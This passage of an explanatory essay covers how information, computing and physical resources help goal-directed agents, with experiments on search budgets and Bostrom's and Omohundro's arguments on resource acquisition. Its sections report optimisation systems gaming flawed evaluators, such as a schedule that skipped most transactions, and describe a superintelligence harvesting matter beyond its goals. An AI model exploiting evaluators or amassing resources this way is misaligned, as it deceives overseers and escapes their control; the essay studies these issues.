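A telescope or a chemical test can help an agent choose without making it better at carrying out its plans. Suppose a paperclip maker can either dig a mine, which will yield 100 paperclips if there is ore in the hill and none otherwise, or recycle scrap, which will certainly yield 40. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of ore. Mining then has an expected yield of 30, so the agent recycles.

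If a perfect detector revealed for free whether there is ore, the agent would mine when there is and recycle otherwise. Its expected yield would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58, so the detector is worth 18 paperclips to it.

A detector that is right 80 per cent of the time still helps. It signals ore in 38 per cent of cases. After a signal, the chance of ore is about 63 per cent, so the agent should mine. Without a signal, the chance is about 10 per cent, so the agent should recycle. The table splits the expected yield of each action between the two possible readings.

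| Action | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | **24** | 6 | 30 |
| Recycle | 15.2 | **24.8** | 40 |

Without the detector, the agent has to choose a whole row, and the better row totals 40. With the detector, it can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 24 + 24.8 = 48.8.

This is the idea behind a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains it step by step. The proof can be laid out as a table with a row for each action and a column for each possible result of an observation. Each cell contains the probability of the result multiplied by the expected reward of the action given that result. An agent that looks before acting can choose the best action for each result, so it can expect the sum of the largest entries in the columns. An agent that doesn't look has to choose a single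 row, so the most it can expect is the largest row total. The sum of the column maxima is always at least as large, because the agent that looks could still choose the same action whatever the result. Free information therefore never lowers expected reward.

The gain is zero if the same action is best whatever the agent observes, even if the observation provides evidence about the ore. A detector that is right only 60 per cent of the time would raise the chance of ore to 39 per cent at most. Mining would then yield at most 39 on average, which is less than the 40 from recycling, so the agent would recycle whatever the reading.

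Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anybody should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell shows that several people had found versions of the answer earlier. Frank Ramsey wrote one in a note that stayed unpublished for decades, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published another in 1931. Good also applied the argument to information an agent already has, by counting a check of the agent's own records as an observation. The agent should check them as long as doing so takes practically no time or effort.

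### What the argument about information assumes

Good's result holds on average, as calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so information can still do harm in a particular case. For example, 14 per cent of the time the hill is barren but the 80 per cent detector signals ore, and the agent digs a useless mine instead of getting 40 paperclips.

The proof also assumes that looking is free, that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and then picks the best action, and that looking doesn't change what the actions are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases where the result fails. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel for its suspense. If she first reads a free summary that names the villain, the summary spoils the novel and she has to settle for the biography.

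In another case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence about them, and has put a dollar in that box. Somebody then offers you a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90 per cent likely to be right. If you ignore the note, you can expect a dollar. If you read it, you will take the box it names, and can expect only 90 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it is likely to cause.)

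These examples refute the claim that free information can never hurt, but they don't count much against the value of ordinary instruments. Reading the summary changes the experience of reading the novel, while testing a hill for ore doesn't remove the ore. In the psychologist's case, information hurts because somebody has arranged the boxes to suit an uninformed choice. Bostrom similarly notes that the usual result assumes that knowledge is neither good nor bad in itself and that agents are not transparent to each other.

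Getting and keeping information usually takes time, effort or storage. According to Bostrom, an agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes too much of these, and may have little use for more intelligence of its own if it has reliable expert advice. He gives the example of the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it needs less once the search is over.

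Good's proof also doesn't directly cover computing power, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that fits the theory perfectly learns nothing from a calculation. A real agent is uncertain about the millionth digit of pi and can find it by running a program, much as it can find ore by running a detector. The reasoning about columns and rows seems to apply here too, but the agent then needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet worked out, and the standard theory doesn't supply them.

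### Answers that improve with time

A delivery van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion orders. A computer checking a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to check them all. Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) discusses systems for problems like this, where computing the best answer is impossible in practice or not worth the expense.

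An anytime algorithm is one that the user can stop at any moment to get the best answer it has found so far. For the van, it could start with any route, repeatedly swap two stops, and keep the new route whenever it is shorter. It may have a tolerable route after a second and a good one after a minute.

If an algorithm stores the best answer it has found and the problem doesn't change, that answer never gets worse with time. This is true even of a program that tries routes at random and remembers the shortest. The next minute may still bring no improvement, because a program may already have the best route or, if it searches by single swaps, may be stuck with one that no single swap can shorten.

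Computing for longer can also leave an agent worse off even as its answer improves, because time has other uses. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher's plan scores 100t/(t + 1) after t seconds of computing, and each second of delay subtracts 4 points. The dispatcher should stop after 4 seconds, when the plan scores 80 and the delay has subtracted 16, leaving 64. A computer twice as fast would produce a better plan in less time. The dispatcher should then stop after about 3 seconds, when the plan scores about 86 and the delay has subtracted about 12, leaving about 74.

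A system that combines several anytime algorithms also has to divide its time between them. A robot might have one that interprets camera images and another that plans a path, and a better picture of the room is of little use if producing it leaves no time to plan. Zilberstein surveys methods for dividing the time.

Because more thinking can improve almost any plan, an agent might use resources from places its goals don't concern. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could still harvest matter elsewhere and build computers from it to calculate better ways of using the resources at home. Bostrom argues that this could continue even with steeply diminishing returns, because mature technology would keep making additional resources easier to get.

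### The "no free lunch" objection

Wolpert and Macready (1997) prove in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no search method beats another on average over all possible problems, which seems to count against any general advantage in search. A method that does better than random search on some problems must do worse on others. Even a method that always moves towards better scores does no better, on this average, than one that always moves towards worse ones.

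The theorem assumes a finite list of candidates and a finite list of possible scores. A problem is any way of assigning a score to each candidate. A search method uses the candidates it has already tried, and their scores, to pick a new one. The theorem compares methods after the same number of distinct tries and weights every possible problem equally.

A small case shows why it holds. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. Whichever candidate a method tries first scores 1 in four of them. Suppose the method tries A first, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Either way, the second candidate scores 1 in two of the four problems that remain possible. A's score gives no information about B or C, so no rule for choosing between them can help.

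In the same example, however, the number of tries matters. Averaged over the eight problems, the best score found is 1/2 after one try, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three. These figures are the same for every method that never repeats a try. The theorem is about how an agent uses a given number of tries, so it doesn't affect the advantage of having more.

Wolpert and Macready calculate this advantage as a benchmark for judging algorithms. When there are very many possible scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the average best score after n distinct tries approaches n/(n + 1), the uniform result from the start of this section. They argue that it is hard to claim an algorithm suits the problem unless its best score improves faster than this benchmark.

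Many practical algorithms return to candidates they have already tried, which cannot improve the best score. An agent with enough memory to record its past tries can avoid these repeats, so memory, like processing speed, can increase the number of distinct candidates it tries.

The theorems are a more serious obstacle for an agent that uses its resources to choose its tries more cleverly. Averaged over all problems, choosing more cleverly brings no gain, and it leaves the agent worse off if it takes computing time that could have gone to more tries. Wolpert and Macready add that a problem's structure helps only if the agent knows what the structure is and uses a method that fits it.

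Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible assignments of scores. In most of those assignments, two almost identical van routes would have unrelated lengths. On a real map, swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes the length only a little, so searching near a good route is a sensible way to find a better one. Wolpert and Macready credit years of research on such routing problems with producing algorithms suited to those problems. How much a larger search budget helps on real problems therefore has to be measured.

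Wolpert and Macready also consider problems that change during the search. If new roadworks close a street, the shortest route found yesterday may be a poor one today. The agent then can't rely on its stored best answer and has to use some of its tries to check whether that answer is still good.

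## What measurements of larger search budgets show

An experimenter can measure how much a larger search budget helps by giving a system more attempts, computing or time on a task and keeping everything else fixed. Most recent experiments of this kind use language models, programs that write text or code and can answer the same question differently each time.

### More attempts at the same question

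In the simplest experiment, a model answers each question k times, and a question counts as solved if any of the answers is right. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the share of questions solved in this way, known as coverage. For most models and tasks, coverage C(k) roughly followed the curve

−log C(k) = a·k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. Each doubling of the attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor, so coverage keeps creeping towards 100 per cent. A few curves didn't fit well, including one for a small Llama model on formal mathematics.

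On a single question with a fixed chance of success, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially, which is faster than any power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that a mixture of easy and hard questions is enough to produce a slower curve on average. The model soon solves the easy questions, and later attempts help only with the hard ones. Suppose the chance of success on one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large set of questions. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then 1/(k + 1), so 10 attempts leave about 9 per cent of the questions unsolved and 100 attempts leave about 1 per cent.

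The research organisation Epoch AI ran ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 OpenAI system, 16 times on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*).

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | |
| 2 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 49% | 4.0 |

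The gain falls by about one percentage point with each doubling. If that continued, the next three doublings would add about 3, 2 and 1 points, which matches Epoch's estimate that about 6 points remained. Sixteen runs can't settle whether the curve really stops there or only flattens. (Epoch has since corrected the problem set, so the shape of the curve is more informative than its height.)

Extra attempts can also substitute for a stronger system. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38 per cent of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the same score as the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Even a second run can help. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems in total, although the runs used different set-ups, which may partly explain why they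 solved different problems.

In all these experiments the researchers had the correct answers. A search that can judge candidate solutions only by a noisy test may pick the wrong one. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, studied search methods that design "scaffolds", programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. The methods evaluated each scaffold three times and picked the one with the best score. When Gideoni et al. evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same questions, their accuracy dropped, because some had scored well by luck. On new questions, all of them did worse than a hand-written scaffold that took a majority vote.

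### The Erdős problems

A formal proof avoids this difficulty, because a computer can check it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought hardest and most interesting. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, capped at $300 of computing or 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

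Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together solved five problems and cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the first run.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
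| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Total spending was eleven times that of the first run and produced two and a half times as many solutions, but these figures don't isolate the effect of spending more. The later attempts also had larger caps and varied set-ups, and Epoch attempted some problems more often than others. Some of the money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again. Much of the rest went on the 63 problems that Astra never solved. Epoch tried 56 of these between two and five times each, for a total of 172 attempts.

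The cost of the first run is also uncertain. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that hit the $300 cap had actually cost between $545 and $572. The $20,000 figure is about what 68 attempts would cost at $300 each, but at the actual cost per attempt, the total is about $37,000.

This mistake allows a better comparison than Epoch's totals do. With its accidentally doubled budget, Astra solved three problems in the first run. Adamczewski and Bloom then struck out problem 1 because it had cost $405. So the same 68 attempts yielded two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. The comparison is still imperfect, because the running total of spending displayed to Astra showed about $160 when it had really spent $300. It might have paced itself differently with an accurate total.

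Of the other two solutions, the one to Problem 548 cost $363, less than Astra spent on the problem without success in the first run, so it seems to have needed another attempt more than a bigger budget. Problem 571 does seem to have needed a bigger budget, since its solution cost $617, more than any attempt in the first run could spend. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more" and call for a systematic study of how much more.

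By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The failures in Epoch's experiment therefore don't show that the remaining problems were out of reach. But these solutions came from outside the experiment, so they can't extend its comparison of budgets.

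### Open-ended optimisation

Other experiments use tasks where an answer can be better or worse, as well as right or wrong. The best-known system for such tasks is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the better programs become the starting point for further changes.

A search like this can use a larger budget by running for more iterations, or by restarting from scratch several times and keeping the best result. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran each of three AlphaEvolve-like methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and the same small language model throughout. From these runs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs or iterations.

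The table gives the expected best score for two of the methods, EvoX and AdaEvolve, after one full run and after forty. A higher score is better on every task.

| Task | EvoX, 1 run | EvoX, 40 runs | AdaEvolve, 1 run | AdaEvolve, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cheap data transfers (thousandths) | 1.19 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Spreading points in a triangle (hundredths) | 2.955 | 3.523 | 3.039 | 3.498 |
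| Packing circles in a square | 2.6141 | 2.6360 | 2.6137 | 2.6358 |
| Scheduling language-model servers | 26.254 | 26.256 | 26.285 | 26.788 |

Increasing the budget fortyfold raised EvoX's expected score by 53 per cent on data transfers and 19 per cent on the triangle problem, but by less than 1 per cent on circle packing and almost nothing on server scheduling. These percentages depend on how each task defines its score, so they can't be compared across tasks. The two methods can be compared on the same task, and on server scheduling AdaEvolve's gain from the extra runs was about 250 times EvoX's.

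Extra iterations often stopped helping early in a run. On server scheduling, EvoX reached its best score within the first 60 of each run's 200 iterations. With a tenth of the full budget on that task, EvoX did best with 4 long runs, while a third method, OpenEvolve, did best with 36 short ones. Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict the best split between the number and length of runs without first running the whole grid, so an agent with a large budget could waste much of it.

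### Plateaus

A search can stop improving because there is nothing better to find. In circle packing, the aim is to fit a fixed number of circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. For 26 circles, several systems have reached a sum of about 2.636 and none has found a larger one, which suggests that this is at or very near the maximum.

A search can also stop improving because it keeps refining the wrong kind of solution. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes a circle-packing run that spent its first 437 generations adjusting neat rows of equal circles. No program that used this layout scored more than about 0.89, where the best known packing scores about 1. In another run, the language model wrote a program at generation 13 that called a standard optimisation library, and the score jumped from 0.56 to 0.84. Every run that finished above 0.99 had also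 found a program that called such a library. An experimenter who stopped the first run after 400 generations would have seen a long period without improvement and might have concluded that more computing was useless.

Curves for single searches therefore tend to look like staircases. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) records the average best score at each quarter of a fixed budget. On the triangle problem, AdaEvolve scored 0.58, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.83, so its score did not improve in the third quarter but rose again in the fourth. On circle packing, it scored 0.69, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.97. A cost-aware method reached 0.97 with the first quarter of the same budget, so on this task using a better method helped about as much as spending several times more.

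### Learning during the search

AlphaEvolve includes earlier attempts in its language model's instructions but doesn't change the model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TTT-Discover, that trains the model during the search. It runs for 50 rounds. In each round, the model generates 512 solutions, many of them starting from earlier good ones. The system scores them and adjusts the model so that solutions like the best ones become more likely. The training favours the best solutions over a good average, because a researcher needs only one record-breaking answer. Each problem costs about $500.

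For comparison, Yuksekgonul and his co-authors had the same model make 25,600 independent attempts, the same number as TTT-Discover, and kept the best.

| Task | Best human result | 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
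| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Speed of a graphics-chip program (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

The minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. Independent attempts were enough to beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. The record has since fallen to 0.380871, according to a search log in *EvoDuet* (2026). On the chip program, by contrast, the best of 25,600 independent attempts took almost four times as long to run as the best human entry, while TTT-Discover's program was faster than any human's.

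The best-of-n formulas assume that every try comes from the same distribution. TTT-Discover's later tries come from a better distribution than its earlier ones, so its returns diminish more slowly. Its training takes computation on top of the 25,600 attempts, however, so its budget is somewhat larger than that of the independent attempts. Unlike them, it also reuses earlier solutions, so some of its advantage may come from reuse rather than learning. OpenEvolve, which reuses solutions without learning, beat the independent attempts on both autocorrelation inequalities but lost to them on minimum overlap. OpenEvolve's long instructions put it at a disadvantage, because they often left the model too little room to finish its answer.

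### What a budget can't buy by itself

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, a sophisticated evolutionary system, with two very simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second also gave the model a random selection of its earlier programs, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

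Restating one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, helped more than any of the search methods. The best bound in the literature was 0.3523, where lower is better, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and his co-authors then restated the problem to make the search easier and cover a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large, which more searching under the original formulation could not have produced.

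Information can have a similar effect. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One was to find small Nikodym sets, sets of points that satisfy a condition about lines. At first, AlphaEvolve's sets were much larger than the best known construction. The researchers then ran it again and told it what size was possible but not how to reach it. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known size up to minor terms.

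The return on a budget also depends on how much searching others have already done. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a search with a $30 budget beat ten published circle-packing records by about 5 per cent on average. But the old records were so weak that the first program beat all ten before the search had improved anything. For example, the record for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, even though adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it.

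### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A language model can also write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, instead of making more attempts. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that accuracy rises with the computing used per question, then levels off early on easy tests and much later on hard ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiments above because much of the variation in computing comes from differences between models.

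In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers varied how much reasoning they asked for with instructions such as "think harder" and an explicit limit on length. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was computer code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. With longer reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same on the first task and improved on the second.

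In the other version, each model answered every question five times and chose how long to reason. The researchers compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70 per cent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest. This drop is larger but harder to interpret, because a model that is already confused may write more. On logic puzzles, several models did better when told to reason for longer, even though most models' longer answers were less accurate when they chose the length themselves.

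An anytime algorithm avoids such losses by keeping the best answer it has found so far, but the models Gema and his co-authors tested had no way to check which answer was best. In the transcripts, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

Gema and colleagues saw no such drop on standard arithmetic tests and built new tasks for that reason, so their results don't show how common the problem is. Training can also remove the drop. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), models that answer questions about sound got worse, or no better, with longer reasoning until the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy then rose with length up to a point. The best version, which also had a penalty for overthinking, peaked at 77.1 per cent with reasoning only about 35 to 40 tokens (word fragments)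 long.

### Over-optimisation of a flawed reward

Oved and colleagues also tested their three methods on scheduling database transactions, where a schedule scores higher the sooner it finishes. One run of AdaEvolve had an expected score of 4,766, and forty runs scored 21,277. The winning program scheduled only one transaction out of each hundred. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. Only two of the forty runs produced such a program, so a single run would have had a 5 per cent chance of producing one.

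Users of AlphaEvolve have encountered the same problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who worked with the system, calls it "meaningless progress" and describes programs that trick the evaluator into giving a high score by returning an unexpected type of data. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that checked a function only at separate points when the condition, such as being positive, had to hold everywhere.

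A flawed reward can also mislead a search gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models that learn from human preferences. Developers usually train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the language model against its predictions. Measuring what people think of the results takes a great many human judgements, so Gao and his co-authors used one fixed reward model, the "gold standard", in place of people. They trained another reward model, the proxy, on the gold standard's judgements, optimised language models against the proxy, and scored the results with the gold standard.

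At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the gold-standard score peaked and then fell. For models optimised by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely, the gold-standard score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates. Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the language model from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from.

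The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero, the score before any optimisation, when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. The table uses invented constants, α = 2 and β = 1.

| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-standard gain | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat, so stopping slightly too late does little harm, but continued optimisation eventually erases the whole gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found over-optimisation with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and selects whichever of n answers has the highest proxy score. So the problem doesn't depend on training the language model.

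Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on human preferences. In the 2024 study, which used GPT-4 to judge quality, the curve above fitted much better than a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than for this exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and his co-authors found no simple law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. This makes it hard to predict how much further a developer could safely optimise after collecting more data.

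If an agent's reward is the number the evaluator produces, a schedule that skips 99 transactions is a better solution, and the larger search helped the agent find it. But if the agent's goal is to run all the transactions and it uses the evaluator only as a guide, the larger search leaves it further from that goal. That agent would do better to use some of its budget on a more reliable evaluator.

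### Equipment

There is less evidence for physical resources than for computing. The experiments above all vary attempts, computing or time. The closest to a test of equipment is by Georgiev and colleagues, who ran AlphaEvolve on the first autocorrelation inequality with 2, 5, 10 or 20 processor threads, which let it work on several programs at once. They averaged the results of 100 runs with 2 threads and of fewer runs with more threads, down to 10 runs with 20 threads.

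The results were noisy, but runs with 20 threads consistently beat the previous best bound much sooner than runs with 2. However, they needed more language model calls in total, because each thread worked partly on its own. More threads would therefore help an agent with a deadline, while an agent that had plenty of time and paid for each call would do better with fewer.

TTT-Discover provides weak evidence that access to the target chip during a search helps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted fast programs for an AMD chip, but the service that timed programs during the search didn't offer that chip. For one competition, they timed candidates on an Nvidia chip instead and used a single AMD chip only to choose among the finished programs. The best of these was no faster than the top human entry. However, this wasn't a controlled comparison, and in the competition shown in the table above,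 programs that the system had timed only on one Nvidia chip also beat the human entries on the AMD chip.

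## Why the same resources serve unrelated goals

The experiments described above gave extra computing power to systems that packed circles, scheduled servers and tried to prove Erdős's conjectures. These tasks have little in common, but the same processors and electricity could have served any of them. If every goal needed its own equipment, more resources could still help each agent, but no single resource would help nearly all of them.

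*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". A system that sought wealth would use its resources to earn money, and an altruistic one would use them to promote world peace. Both would need space, time, matter and free energy, because all computing and building uses them.

### What one kilowatt-hour can do

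A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, enough to run a small electric heater for an hour. The table gives rough figures for other uses.

| Use | What one kilowatt-hour provides |
|---|---|
| Computation | About 5 billion billion operations on an AI chip |
| Manufacture | Enough heat to melt 2 kilograms of scrap steel, or 2,000 paperclips' worth |
| Transport | About 6 kilometres in an electric car |
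| Measurement | 100 hours of a 10-watt camera |
| Protection | 10 hours of a 100-watt pump that keeps a basement dry |

The chess robot would probably use a kilowatt-hour for computation, and the paperclip maker would probably use it for manufacturing. An agent that counts the sand on Boracay could use it to power cameras. Most agents would have some use for several of these resources, since even the sand counter has to travel along the beach and keep its records dry.

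A machine that bends wire into paperclips helps with far fewer goals than energy does. It may help the paperclip maker more than a kilowatt-hour would, but the chess robot can only sell it or melt it down.

### The energy cost of a calculation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

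Real chips use far more energy per operation. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That comes to about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation at full speed, though newer chips use less.

| | Energy for each | Number per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules | 1.2 × 10^27 |
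| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10^−13 joules | 5 × 10^18 |

The second number is about 240 million times the first, but this ratio overstates the room for improvement, because an ordinary chip erases many bits when it multiplies two 16-bit numbers. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, a chip at Landauer's limit would do about 240,000 times as many operations per kilowatt-hour as the H100.

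Erasure can reach the limit only if it is infinitely slow. Faster erasure takes extra energy, and halving the time doubles that extra energy. An agent with time to spare could therefore use less energy for the same calculation, which makes time and energy partly interchangeable. Omohundro also mentions reversible computation, which erases nothing and so could in principle avoid the limit. Whether a reversible computer would save energy in practice depends on how its hardware works.

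### Bostrom's condition about technology

Bostrom argues that the value of a resource depends on its possible uses, which depend in turn on the available technology. Electricity, for example, is useful only to an agent that has equipment to run on it, and a medieval blacksmith could have done very little with a tonne of uranium ore.

Bostrom argues that mature technology would remove most of these restrictions. A superintelligence could use extra computing power to run faster or for longer, or to create simulated civilisations. It could turn extra matter into backup systems and defences. He thinks projects like these could easily use up more than one planet's resources. Almost any goal would benefit from at least one of these projects. A backup would protect the sand counter's count, for instance, even though its goal doesn't involve civilisations.

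Mature technology would also make resources easier to collect. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spaceship that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. One successful probe could eventually settle a large part of the observable universe, so the agent would need to launch only one.

Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways to collect and convert resources may often find that acquiring more isn't worthwhile. Better technology also takes effort to obtain, learn to use and combine with what the agent already has.

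How much computing an agent can get from sunlight or plants depends on how well it can convert their energy into electricity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the sunlight falling on each square metre of land at 10^7 joules a day, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours. They also cite an estimate that the living matter on an average square metre holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy, or 28 kilowatt-hours. A solar panel that converts a fifth of the sunlight would run an H100 for just under 50 minutes a day. A power station that converts 30 per cent of the chemical energy would run it for about 12 hours, but only once. Without a panel or a power station, the chess robot would get no computing from either source.

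An agent can also lack the knowledge it needs to use a resource. Omohundro suggests that a weak system could protect its energy by "energy encryption", scrambling ordered energy, such as starlight, so that only the owner can unscramble it. If a stronger system attacked, the weaker one could destroy the key and leave the attacker with nothing useful. The idea is speculative, but it illustrates how the value of the same energy can depend on what an agent knows.

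Trade can partly replace mature technology. A chess robot that owned a forest could not turn trees into processors, but it could sell the timber and buy a computer. This works only if somebody wants the timber and will deal with the robot. In Defoe's novel, Robinson Crusoe finds gold and silver coins on a wrecked ship and reflects that one knife is worth the whole heap. (He takes the money anyway.)

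### Omohundro's resource balance principle

An agent with a flexible resource has to decide how much to put into each use. Omohundro illustrates his answer, the resource balance principle, with the heart and lungs, which compete for space in the chest. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space. At the best division, a little more space would help the body equally whichever organ got it.

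Suppose a robot has 25 kilowatt-hours a day to divide between its processor and its motors. If the processor gets x kilowatt-hours and the motors get y, the robot scores 30√x + 40√y. The marginal value of energy is then 15/√x points per kilowatt-hour in the processor and 20/√y in the motors.

| Processor | Motors | Score | Marginal value in processor | Marginal value in motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
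| 16 | 9 | 240 | 3.75 | 6.67 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 247.5 | 4.24 | 5.66 |
| 9 | 16 | **250** | 5 | 5 |

In the first two rows, the robot could raise its score by moving some energy from the processor to the motors. In the third, moving energy in either direction would not raise its score.

Now suppose another robot depends more on thinking and scores 40√x + 30√y. It should give 16 units to its processor and 9 to its motors, the reverse of the first robot's best division. It also scores 250, and its marginal value of energy is also 5, so one more kilowatt-hour would be worth about the same to each robot.

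In his talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) presents the principle as universal, covering computational as well as physical resources. He applies it to memory. A system that has learned something about tigers that might save its life should store that memory in full. It should compress less important memories and forget useless ones, because the space would be more useful for other things.

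The best division can leave marginal values unequal, because the agent should give nothing to a use that is always less valuable than another. Equal marginal values also don't guarantee the best division unless returns diminish. If a rocket needs 100 tonnes of fuel to reach orbit and an agent divides 100 tonnes equally between two rockets, neither reaches orbit. One more tonne in either rocket would add nothing, so the marginal values are equal, but the agent should have put all the fuel in one rocket.

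### Shortages and exchange

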